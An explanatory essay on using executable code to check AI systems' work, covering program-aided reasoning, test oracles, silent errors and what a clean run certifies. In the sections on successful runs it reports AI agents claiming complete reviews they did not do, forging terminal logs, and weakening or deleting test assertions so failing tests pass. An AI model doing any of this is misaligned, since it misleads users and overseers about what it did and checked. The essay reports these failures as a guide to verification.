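# Executable code as checkable work from AI systems: what running a program certifies and which errors survive

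## Why ask an AI system for code that can be run

An executable artifact is code, together with its inputs and settings, that someone else can run to regenerate a result. Scientists and engineers exchanged such artifacts long before AI systems could produce them. Language models became able to write working programs in the early 2020s, and someone who wants a calculation, a data analysis or a simulation from an AI system can now ask for the program along with the answer and run it. Running it checks part of the work, so the person has to take less on trust. How much less depends on the task and on what the person does with the program.

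### Text and programs

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing text piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. It produces a poem, a legal summary and the total of a column of figures in the same way, and it has been weakest at the arithmetic. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, write that models struggle with precise computation, among other things, when they work from their training alone. Newer models calculate much better than early ones did, but a reader can't tell from a number in a sentence whether the model worked it out carefully or produced something plausible.

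Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In principle a reader can follow the steps and find the bad one. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a chain containing errors and asked them to understand it, find the faulty steps and explain the causes. The users complained that the chain was long and repetitive, and that it jumped in ways that left them unable to trace a conclusion back to its premises. They had little besides web search and their own knowledge to check it with. Nine people is a small sample, but their complaints are plausible because a chain can run past a hundred steps and return to earlier ones.

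In a larger experiment, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often readers notice errors in AI-written reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* reports that 800 people each read one argument about a moral scenario with a picture, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. Readers flagged 69% of the arguments with an inserted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and 39% of those with a necessary step removed. When the argument had no error, 15.5% of readers still reported one. A confident tone lowered detection further but barely changed how often readers agreed with the verdict. The researchers chose moral questions as a worst case, because nothing outside the text can show a reader that the verdict is wrong, so readers may catch more errors in arithmetic. Omissions are probably hard to catch there too, because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to notice.

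An interpreter takes code in a language such as Python, carries out the instructions one after another, and returns the output. Given the same code, data and settings, it normally returns the same result, whoever wrote the code and however confident they sounded. It has no information about what the code is for, so it will average a column of postcodes if the code tells it to, even though the average is meaningless. In program-aided reasoning, a model writes the program and the interpreter does the calculation.

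### Producing an answer and judging one

Anyone who can count to nine can check a finished sudoku grid in a few minutes by confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes holds every digit once and that the printed clues are still in place. Filling the grid may take an hour and requires skill that checking does not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) traces the difference to search. Anyone who can test candidate solutions can also find a solution by testing one candidate after another, so the two jobs differ in the work of going through the candidates. Computer scientists have not settled whether some method can always avoid that search, which is the P versus NP question.

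Other work takes about as long to check as to produce, or longer. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum means doing it again. He says the same of some data-processing programs, because following someone else's code can take as long as writing one's own. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. His most extreme example is a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose and years to evaluate.

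A forecast such as "Sales will rise 8% next year" takes a moment to write but can't be checked until next year. Testing the forecaster on past years avoids the wait, but it works badly when the forecaster is a language model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe many ways later information can leak into such a test, and they doubt that good scores carry over to real forecasting. For a policy judgement, even waiting may not help, since two people can accept every figure and still disagree about whether the policy is good.

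The same unevenness appears when models do the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using models both to solve problems and to judge solutions. They measured how much a checker helps with a quantity they call verifier gain:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

If a solver is right half the time, and 70% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 20 percentage points. Gains were larger for sudoku, logic problems and school mathematics than for questions of fact, where the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver. They were smallest when a model judged its own answers. They also shrank as the solver and checker became more alike, because a checker tends to accept wrong answers that resemble its own. So having a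 second model read the first one's prose can be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

The evidence that models judge work better than they produce it is encouraging but thin on harder material. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended frontier mathematics, three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and their judgements were checked against those of human annotators. Each model's rate of correct judgements was consistently higher than its rate of correct steps. This comparison slightly overstates the models' skill at judging, because a judge that called every step correct would score exactly the rate of correct steps. Only the margin above that rate counts as skill. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes research on tasks where models are better at producing answers than at judging them.

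### One claim, delivered two ways

Many questions that people put to AI systems contain a computation wrapped in a judgement, and code can separate the two. Suppose a shop changed its courier on 1 March 2026 and the owner asks whether deliveries got faster. The answer comes back as a sentence: average delivery time fell 12%. To check it, the owner would have to find the order records, decide which orders count and work out two averages, which amounts to doing the task again. Now suppose the system sends the order file and this program:

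```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv", parse_dates=["ordered", "delivered"])
orders = orders.dropna(subset=["delivered"])
orders["days"] = (orders["delivered"] - orders["ordered"]).dt.days
before = orders.loc[orders["ordered"] < "2026-03-01", "days"].mean()
after = orders.loc[orders["ordered"] >= "2026-03-01", "days"].mean()
print(round(before, 2), round(after, 2), round(after / before - 1, 2))
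```

The program reads the file, drops every order that has no delivery date, counts the days from order to delivery, and averages them on each side of 1 March. Its output is 5.0, 4.4 and −0.12: five days before, 4.4 days after, a fall of 12%. With the file, the program and the output in hand, the owner can:

- run the program and see whether the same three numbers come back, which takes seconds and no statistics;
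- try it on four invented orders, two from February that took 4 and 6 days and two from March that took 4 days each, where anyone can see that the answer should be 5, 4 and a fall of 20%;
- count the orders that the third line throws away. If many recent parcels are still on the road, the slowest ones are missing from the second average, and deliveries may not have got faster at all;
- replace `mean` with `median`, or move the date by a month, and see how much of the 12% is left;
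- run the same program on next quarter's orders;
- give the file to another person or another model, ask for a separate program and compare the results.

If a prose explanation left out the step that drops undelivered orders, readers would rarely notice. Here the step is a visible line of code, and the owner can ask about it. Code does not always make such steps visible. Pandas, the Python library that the program uses, leaves missing values out of an average by default, so a version without the third line would print the same numbers without showing that lost parcels had been left out.

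If the file holds 40,000 orders, the owner no longer has to trust 40,000 subtractions and two long sums, because a machine will repeat them on demand. The owner still has to judge the seven lines of code, but there would be only seven even with forty million orders. Longer programs raise the problem Wei describes for data-processing code, which can take as much work to read properly as to write. His remedy is to prepare an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance, so that a person can check any number of candidate solutions quickly.

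Running the program can help answer only part of the question. It cannot show that the file records the deliveries accurately, or that the courier caused the change. Even for the part it can help answer, a run that ends without an error certifies less than it seems to.

The same limit applies to the forecast. A program can show which past sales and growth formula produced the 8%, and a reader can change either one to see how the figure changes, but next year's sales remain just as uncertain.

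### Specification and oracle

For a machine to check the program as well as run it, someone also has to supply a specification and an oracle. The specification states what the program should do, in words or in a formal language. The oracle determines whether an output is right, and can be a known answer, a reference program, or a rule.

Writing a specification is harder than it sounds. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number. Another returns 1, 3, 4, dropping any number that occurs more than once. Both programs run without errors, and both fit the request. A user who wants the second result can rule out the first with a formal condition: every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that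 occurs exactly once in the original list must be in the result.

Formal conditions can be wrong too. Lahiri describes one that expert reviewers had rated strong, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. An empty result always meets that condition, even when the lists share elements. Automated testing exposed the gap, but no test can determine what the user wanted, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

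One way to get that information is to ask the user about specific cases. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user about an example, such as whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder eliminates every candidate that keeps repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, those who worked this way judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often as those who did not.

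The term "test oracle" dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues. They define a test oracle as a function D that accepts or rejects a record of a program's inputs and outputs, though it may give no verdict on some records. They compare D with an ideal oracle G that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D ⇒ G), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G ⇒ D).

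Every programmer has one test oracle that takes no extra work, which is to reject any program that crashes. For a program that should finish and print a number, this oracle is complete, because a correct program would not crash. It is far from sound, because it accepts any wrong number the program prints.

Most real questions come with no specification and no better oracle than that. The shop owner has not said whether weekends count, when the clock starts or what to do about parcels that never arrived, and may have no opinion until someone asks. There is also no known answer to compare with, because an owner who had one would not have needed to ask. Barr and colleagues found that most software testers in industry were in a similar position, with no formal specification to work from, and had to judge outputs by hand.

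*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a test needs an input and a judgement of the output, called an oracle, and that a model can write the oracle and get it wrong. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) adds that models tend to write wrong or incomplete checks even for correct code, and that users, especially non-experts, often cannot provide an oracle of their own.

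Partial oracles are easier to find. Nobody knows in advance what the delivery program should print, but reversing the rows must not change its output, and duplicating every order must not change either average. A program that breaks either rule is wrong, but one that follows both may still be wrong, for instance about the undelivered parcels.

### From question to reported answer

The owner's question goes through several steps before someone acts on the answer. The owner asks in ordinary words. The model picks one reading of the question, often without mentioning the choice, and writes a program for it. The interpreter runs the program on some data and returns numbers or an error message. The model then reads the output and writes the sentence that the owner sees.

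The interpreter handles only one of these stages, and mistakes can enter at the others. The program may correctly compute the answer to a different question from the one the owner asked. Two careful analysts may write different but defensible programs and get different percentages. The sentence reporting a correct output may also be wrong.

Code can be checked further at several stages. Rerunning it from the raw data shows whether it produces the same number again. Conditions inside the code can stop it when an impossible value appears, and tests on many generated inputs, or a second program by another author, can reveal faults that the first run did not. A simulation needs all of these checks and more, because a program can solve its equations perfectly even when they misdescribe the real system. In the end, an owner, a reviewer or a weaker model that could not have done the work has to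 decide how much of it to believe.

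## How a model reasons by writing a program

In program-aided reasoning, the answer is whatever the interpreter prints. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) set out the method in *PAL* (short for "program-aided language models") and compared it with reasoning in prose.

### One word problem, step by step

The method needs no retraining. It uses few-shot prompting, which places a handful of solved examples before a new question so that the model continues in the same way. In a chain-of-thought prompt, each example has a question, a solution in sentences and an answer. Gao and colleagues rewrote the sentences as short programs and left out the answers, because the interpreter would compute them.

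One of their questions concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves are left? A solution in the PAL style looks like this:

```python
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + loaves_returned
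print(answer)
```

The interpreter prints 74. The model never writes that number, so it cannot get the sum wrong.

With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model answered 62. Its arithmetic was correct (200 − 132 − 6 = 62), but it had subtracted the returned loaves when it should have added them. An interpreter would not catch that mistake, because a program with a minus sign in front of `loaves_returned` would run without error and print 62. The mistake is easier for a reader to spot in the program, though, because the sign is next to a descriptive variable name.

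The variable names also affect the model's accuracy, although the interpreter ignores them. When Gao and colleagues replaced them with single letters, the share of problems solved fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain of thought. Adding explanatory comments beside the single letters raised it to 69.0%. Squeezing each example program into one line gave the lowest share, 47.8%. The model evidently uses the lines it has already written as working notes for the next one.

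The model also has to do the work that calculation can't. To count the vegetables in a list that includes a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower and three fridges, it has to decide which items are vegetables and write down how many there are of each, and the interpreter only adds up those numbers.

### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues tried PAL on 13 sets of problems. Eight held school word problems, three asked about objects, dates or a small table, and two tested counting and copying. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, for both methods. These are some of the results, as percentages of problems solved:

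| Problems | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Colours of objects in a row | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Working out dates | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Counting objects of one kind | 73.0 | 96.7 |

GSM-Hard replaces one number in each GSM8K question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. The solution method stays the same, so a drop in the score should come mostly from the arithmetic. The researchers checked this on 25 questions by comparing the model's prose for the small-number and large-number versions, and the reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them.

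One question asks how many yellow cars there are at a bumper-car rink. In the large-number version, the model set up the correct subtraction, 75 − 9,318,738 − 9,318,736 − 27,956,208, but gave the result as −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607. An interpreter would have done the subtraction correctly, but the answer would still have been a negative number of cars.

The answer key for GSM-Hard came largely from PAL. Where a PAL program had solved the original question, the researchers put the large number into that program and used its output as the correct answer. A program that had solved the original question by luck would therefore have added a wrong answer to the key. The researchers inspected 25 of the programs and found no such case. The procedure may favour PAL a little, but probably not by enough to explain a 38-point gap.

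Writing a program helps a model reason only if the model can code well enough. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, PAL solved 8.6% of GSM8K problems and chain of thought solved 26.5%. With its successor, text-davinci-002, PAL solved 65.8% and chain of thought 46.9%.

### Other languages and other executors

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) published nearly the same idea shortly afterwards in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They reported an average gain of around 12% over chain of thought across five sets of mathematical word problems and three sets of questions about financial data.

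A model can also write input for programs other than a Python interpreter. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes Logic-LM and LINC, which translate a question into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that works out what follows from them. LLM+P does the same for planning problems, and Binder translates questions into SQL, a database query language.

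A solver checks every step of the deduction but not the translation into formulas, so a translation error can go unnoticed. Suppose the rule is "Only members may enter the pool" and Ana is a member. The correct formula is "if someone may enter, that person is a member", which doesn't settle whether Ana may enter. If a model reverses the formula to "if someone is a member, that person may enter", the solver produces a valid proof that Ana may enter. Yang and colleagues list consistent translation among the main difficulties of the approach.

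Many questions include a step that no interpreter or solver can carry out. *Chain of Code* (2023) handles these by letting the model stand in for the interpreter. Suppose the shop owner wants to know how many customer reviews complain about late parcels:

```python
complaints = 0
for review in reviews:
    if complains_about_late_parcel(review):
        complaints += 1
print(complaints)
```

Python can go through a set of reviews and count the complaints, but it has no function that recognises a complaint. The model supplies the result of that step for each review, and the interpreter runs the rest of the program. Chain of Code calls the model in this role an "LMulator". Anyone can rerun the counting, but a person has to check the model's verdicts on the reviews. Each verdict is short and can be checked separately.

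At the far end of this range, no code runs. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) gave a model the names and descriptions of a program's functions, with records of what the functions had returned on a few examples, and asked it to write such a record for a new question. Accuracy across 23 varied tasks hardly changed, at 86.4% against 85.5% for ordinary chain of thought, but the steps were easier to inspect. The researchers could rerun a single step by itself and could often locate the step where an answer had gone wrong.

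### Why the interpreter has to be real

If a model can imitate an interpreter for one line, it could in principle do so for a whole program. Gao and colleagues tested this by having Codex write a program and then state its output. Codex solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the code and 19.7% when the model answered without writing out any steps.

Models have since become far better at predicting what a program will do. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, on 427 short Python programs. For each program, the models predicted what would happen with five ordinary inputs, five at the edge of what the program allows and two invalid ones. Success rates ran from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of input. Overall, 1,716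 of the 20,496 predictions were wrong, about one in twelve.

An error rate of one in twelve is high for programs that average around ten lines. If a longer calculation combined ten such programs and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 42% of the time.

Simple calculation errors were the most common. One model calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 and, another time, counted 96 items in a list of 100. On another problem it built the correct string, "aaayyyaba", but reported it as "aaayyyaab". The programs that caused errors had fewer branches on average than those that caused none, so a predicted output is not necessarily correct just because the code looks simple.

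The researchers then computed the correct value in Python for 439 of the calculation errors and gave it to the model, which fixed 58% of them. In the rest, the model failed to use the value properly, made a new mistake or had other faults in its reasoning. Models that disregard a tool's output are a separate problem.

These results leave open whether writing code improves the reasoning or only makes execution possible. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two on 40 kinds of task, including long arithmetic, sorting and hard optimisation problems. Six models solved each problem in three ways:

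- reasoning in prose, 17.2% correct;
- writing a program and working through it in text, 17.4%;
- writing the same program and running it in Python, 48.8%.

Nearly all of the gain came from running the program. In 33.1% of cases, Python got the right answer and the model executing the same code did not, while the reverse happened in 1.6%. The gap widened as problems grew larger. Even with Python, more than half of the answers were wrong. The six models included the small models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger ones would do better in prose.

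### Taking turns with the interpreter

A PAL program is finished before the model sees any output, so the model cannot react to a surprising result. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes the next development, tool-integrated reasoning, in which prose and code alternate. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, write one round as:

code_t = model(question, history_t)

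result_t = interpreter(code_t)

history_{t+1} = history_t + code_t + result_t

The history holds everything so far, including the model's own prose. The model reads the result, then either writes more code or ends with an answer. The result may be an error message, which the model can use to correct the program. In PAL the interpreter's output is the answer, but here the model writes the answer itself, so it can also misreport what the program returned.

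A problem from Bai and colleagues shows how a model can split its work between prose and code. The problem asks for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z, where z is a complex number of magnitude 4. In prose, the model derived the real part, 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, and recalled that the maximum of such an expression is √(324² + 432²). It then ran a program that calculated the square root and printed 540, which is correct. Rerunning the code would confirm the square root, which was the easiest step, but would not check the derivation.

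Code can even hide a mistake. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a counting problem on which a model reasoned its way to 2420/32, or 75.625, which had to be wrong because a count is a whole number. The model then wrote the same faulty assumptions into a single Python call. The program used whole-number division, which drops the fraction, and the model answered 75. The correct answer was 88. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* identifies this pattern, in which the model finishes its derivation in prose and runs code only to confirm the answer, as a general weakness of tool-integrated reasoning.

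### Training a model to use code

Access to an interpreter does not by itself improve a model's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues gave Python to two versions of Qwen3, a family of open models trained to reason at length in prose, and tested them on hard competition problems. The larger version almost never called the interpreter, and its score fell from 66% to 58%. The smaller one fell from 54.3% to 50.3%.

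Training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions that mix prose, code and output. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, explain that the training score counts only the text and code the model has to produce. It excludes the interpreter's output because the model should learn to use results rather than predict them.

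The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with known answers, runs real code along the way, and receives a reward of +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training compares them:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the choices in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

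Cheng and colleagues gave no reward for calling the interpreter, since a model could collect such a reward with pointless calls. Instead, they chose problems hard enough that using code would be worthwhile. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a faulty program that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a sound one, and nothing in the training directly rewards code that a reader can follow.

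The first stage can make the model worse if the examples are too uniform. After fine-tuning on solutions that all used code, the smaller Qwen3 model dropped from 54.3% to 34.1% when it had no interpreter. It still wrote programs, made up their outputs and reasoned from them. Mixing in solutions written only in prose brought the score back up to 49.0%.

### Where code helps and where it does not

After both stages of training, Cheng and colleagues' larger model, TRICE-30B, averaged 81.9% on five sets of competition mathematics, up from 67.1% for the Qwen3 model it came from. Without the Python interpreter, it averaged 72.8%. So about nine of the fifteen points came from having Python available, and the other six came from training, which also improved the model's prose reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, TRICE-30B reached 99.2%.

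When Cheng and colleagues sorted the solved problems by what the code was for, they found that it was used more often for exploration than for arithmetic, such as working out small cases to find a pattern or searching through all possible arrangements. Prose is poorly suited to this because it has to spell out every case. The model also improved in other fields, although the training data was all mathematics. TRICE-30B scored 53.0% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 44.9% for the original model.

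Bai and colleagues compared reasoning in prose with reasoning in code on problems from the AIME and from a harder olympiad-level set. Code brought large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), but only marginal ones in geometry, even after reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that a geometry problem usually depends on seeing how the figure fits together, and exact calculation does not help a model that gets this wrong.

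### Confidence in the answer

A user would also like to know which answers to doubt. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, measured this for PAL and chain of thought. They asked each question ten times and took as the model's confidence the share of attempts that agreed on an answer. They then grouped answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

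ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

If 60 of 100 answers come with 90% confidence but only 70% of those 60 are right, and the other 40 are perfectly calibrated, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

Across five sets of problems and four models, PAL had the lower error in 75% of the comparisons. It was better in every comparison for the two OpenAI models and in half of them for Meta's two open LLaMA models. GPT-3.5's error on counting objects fell from 0.38 to 0.03. The advantage for the OpenAI models remained after allowing for PAL's higher accuracy, but there was no significant effect for the LLaMA models.

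Kabra and colleagues link the improvement to the fact that a model's programs for one question resemble each other more than its prose solutions do. However, similar programs can share the same mistake. If a model misreads the bakery question the same way ten times, all ten programs print 62, and the measured confidence is 100%. Voting among programs has the same weakness.

All four models are now old, and the problem remains open for newer systems. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) treats models' own confidence as poorly calibrated. It proposes that systems that call tools use a separate estimator built from a model's internal states.

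A program that runs without errors is also only weak evidence that the answer is right. Bai and colleagues examined 960 answers from their trained model, of which 36% were right. All the code ran without errors in 60.6% of the right answers and 36.0% of the wrong ones. By those figures, an answer had about a 49% chance of being right if all its code ran without errors, and about a 26% chance if at least one run failed.

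### What the strongest models gain

PAL's original advantage on ordinary word problems has probably shrunk to very little, since models now make few mistakes in short calculations. Writing a program still helps when a problem has too many steps or cases to write out in prose. TRICE-30B, using Python, outscored two much larger models that reasoned only in prose, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of competition problems. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 was about two points on the easiest set and more than five on each of the others.

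Cheng and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and about 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so applying their results to the strongest closed models takes some guesswork. Those models need less help with arithmetic and probably choose better when to run code. They can still fit only so many cases into a written argument, and the gain from an interpreter should last longest on problems that require large searches. On APEX 2025, a set of olympiad problems, TRICE-30B solved 16.7% with Python and none without it. The original Qwen3 model also solved none.

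## What a successful run certifies

A run that ends without an error shows that this program produced this output on this input in this environment. It doesn't certify what would happen if the program, input or environment changed. Programmers call such a run successful because it ended without an error, whether or not the output is correct.

The environment a program runs in is easy to forget. It includes the language version, the libraries and the build settings. In the programming language Rust, a sum that is too large for its allotted space stops a program built in debug mode. Given the same source code and input, a release build by default continues with a wrong number, so the run doesn't reveal the fault.

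### The log and the model's account of it

A successful run certifies something only if the evidence is the interpreter's own log, which the system running the code writes during execution and the model cannot edit. A model's claim that it ran the program and got 150 is predicted text, and so is any block of output it writes in its message.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how far agents' reports can diverge from the record of what they did. They asked 12 models, working as agents that open files and run commands by themselves, to review sets of files for purposes such as a security audit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. These percentages do not carry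 over to reports of program output, because the tasks involved reading files. The researchers could identify the unread files only because they had the recorded tool calls.

An AI system can invent a program's output. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users of AI coding tools had reported. In 86 of them, the model claimed an action without evidence of having taken it, and 53 involved forged evidence such as a fake terminal log. Users choose what to report, so these counts don't show how often such failures occur. They are still reason enough to take the log directly from the system that ran the code, or to rerun the program.

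### From the question to the report

Suppose the shop owner asks for last month's net revenue, meaning sales minus refunds. Six links connect the question to the written answer, and running the program checks only some of them.

| Link | Example of a fault | What a clean run shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the question | The owner meant revenue without tax, and the model included it | Nothing |
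| Data | The file lacks the last week's refunds | The program could read the file |
| Program | The code subtracts refunds twice | Every instruction that ran was legal |
| Environment | An old library treats blanks as zeros | This setup can run the program |
| Output | The program rounds the total too coarsely | The program printed exactly this |
| Report | The model writes "profit" for "revenue" | Nothing |

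A run tests only the lines it executes. If a program processes last month's refunds and none were in a foreign currency, its currency conversion code never ran and may not work.

Many programs fetch data through an API, an interface for requesting it from another system, and this step can fail before the program has any data to process. *SilentProbe* (2026) reports on 219 deliberately altered requests to the services of 27 vendors. Some malformed requests produced an explicit error, while others failed silently. The form in which a service stated its rules predicted which would happen, but the vendor's identity did not.

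Execution tests the environment link better, provided that someone runs the program. In *DeployBench* (2026), five frontier models tried to install and run 51 pieces of published research software. Pass rates ranged from 7.8% to 51.0%, and in 102 of the 181 failures the agent had stopped on its own. A user who tried to run the software would have discovered the problem quickly.

### Faults that execution exposes

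A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Code that compiles can still crash when it runs, which is called a runtime error. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 AI-written programs that had failed with compile or runtime errors. Seven models wrote them in four languages as solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems.

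| Language | Failed to compile | Failed while running | Overflow, share of runtime errors | Misread input, share of runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 9,953 | 5,605 | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Java | 6,996 | 8,279 | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| C | 12,304 | 9,135 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Rust | 23,416 | 11,038 | 44.0% | 22.2% |

The shares come from the runs with a plain prompt, but the counts also include runs in which the model first reasoned step by step.

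Many of the faults were basic. More than half of the C++ compile errors came from using part of a library without loading it. The most common runtime error in C++, C and Java was trying to access an item outside a list, such as the eleventh item in a list of ten. People can find these faults without reading the code, because the machine stops and usually reports the line.

However, whether the machine stops depends on the language. Overflow, in which a number outgrows its allotted space, was the most common runtime error in Rust because the Rust programs checked for it. C, C++ and Java programs normally continue with the wrong value. A Java or Rust program written for the wrong input layout would stop, but a C or C++ program may read wrong values and print a wrong answer because the usual input functions in those languages skip blank lines.

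Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but printed wrong answers, because recognising those requires knowing what the program was for. Their total therefore counts only the faults that the machine detected. Their repair experiment gives some idea of how common wrong answers are. They returned the test results to the models and allowed up to two more attempts. Depending on the type of runtime error, 20% to 34% of the programs then ran but gave wrong output, and only 4% to 10% passed all the tests. Among the programs that no longer crashed, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by at least five to two.

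None of the seven models is among the newest, and better models make far fewer of these visible mistakes. GPT-oss:120b, the most recent of the group, produced 102 C++ compile errors under the plain prompt, while the much smaller Qwen2.5:14b produced 2,486.

### Runs that succeed with wrong numbers

A silent error is a wrong result from code that finishes with no sign of failure. Overflow can produce plausible ones. Java's ordinary whole-number type cannot hold anything above 2,147,483,647, and a sum that passes the limit wraps round to the negative end of the range. If a program adds up sales of 1,500,000,000 pence from each of a company's three regions, the running total after two regions is −1,294,967,296, which would alarm anyone who saw it. After the third it is 205,032,704. The program prints only this last figure, about £2 million, when the true total is £45 million.

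Programmers can also write the silence in. An exception handler is code that takes over when an error occurs, and it can do something sensible, such as trying a download again. It can also return a default value and let the program continue:

```python
def refund_total(path):
    try:
        return pd.read_csv(path)["refund"].sum()
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the refund file is missing, or someone has renamed the column, this function returns 0. The program then reports gross sales as net revenue, and the output looks the same as it would in a month with no refunds. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes this as typical of AI coding tools, whose code tends to catch every error and return a value that implies success when it should have stopped.

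Agents that learn from error messages have a reason to remove the message without fixing the fault. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found this in AI-written tests that use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a payment service. Such a test should contain assertions, which make it fail if a condition is false, to check that the program called the mock correctly. Among faulty tests that nevertheless ran, wrong or missing assertions accounted for 67% of the agents' errors in Java and 82% in Python. The agents had often got a failing test to run by weakening or deleting its assertions.

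### A join that adds 100 to revenue

The owner's shop has three orders: A for 100, B for 50 and C for 30. Customer A has received two refunds, of 20 and 10. Net revenue is 180 − 30 = 150. An AI system writes this program:

```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.DataFrame({"id": ["A", "B", "C"], "amount": [100, 50, 30]})
refunds = pd.DataFrame({"id": ["A", "A"], "refund": [20, 10]})
joined = orders.merge(refunds, on="id", how="left")
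print(joined["amount"].sum() - joined["refund"].sum())
```

The `merge` line joins the two tables by matching order numbers. Order A matches two refunds, so it gets two rows:

| id | amount | refund |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 50 | none |
| C | 30 | none |

The amounts now add up to 280, the refunds still add up to 30, and the program prints 250. Every instruction worked as the pandas manual describes. Anyone who knew that gross sales were 180 would see that net sales can't be 250, but the program never prints gross sales.

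Duplicated rows are a common enough bug in database queries to have their own remedies. In *ModularSQL*, Zhou and Lin (2026) examined AI-written SQL for 1,532 benchmark questions. One system got 72.06% of the questions right under the usual scoring method, which ignores repeated rows, and 65.86% when they counted the repeats. The system had already used error messages to revise its queries, but a query that duplicates rows raises no error.

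Their safeguard flags a result when at least 80% of its rows are repeats. It would miss the revenue error, because the four joined rows all differ and the final output is a single number. Counting each distinct amount once would give the correct total of 150 here, but only because no two orders have the same amount. If order C had also been for 50, that method would drop one of the two equal orders and report 120 instead of 170. A sound program adds up the refunds for each order before joining the tables, so that A appears once.

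### How much a perfect program would help

Suppose, for illustration, that the model reads the question correctly 90% of the time, the data are right 95% of the time, the program 90% and the report 95%. Suppose also that the other two links never fail, that failures are independent and that two errors never cancel out. The answer is then right with probability

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.73

With a perfect program, this becomes

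0.90 × 0.95 × 1.00 × 0.95 = 0.81

Perfect code would remove eight of the 27 percentage points of error. Running the code removes less, because it catches only the programs that fail visibly. If half the faulty programs crash and the owner discards them, the remaining programs are right 0.90/0.95 = 94.7% of the time, and their answers are right 77% of the time.

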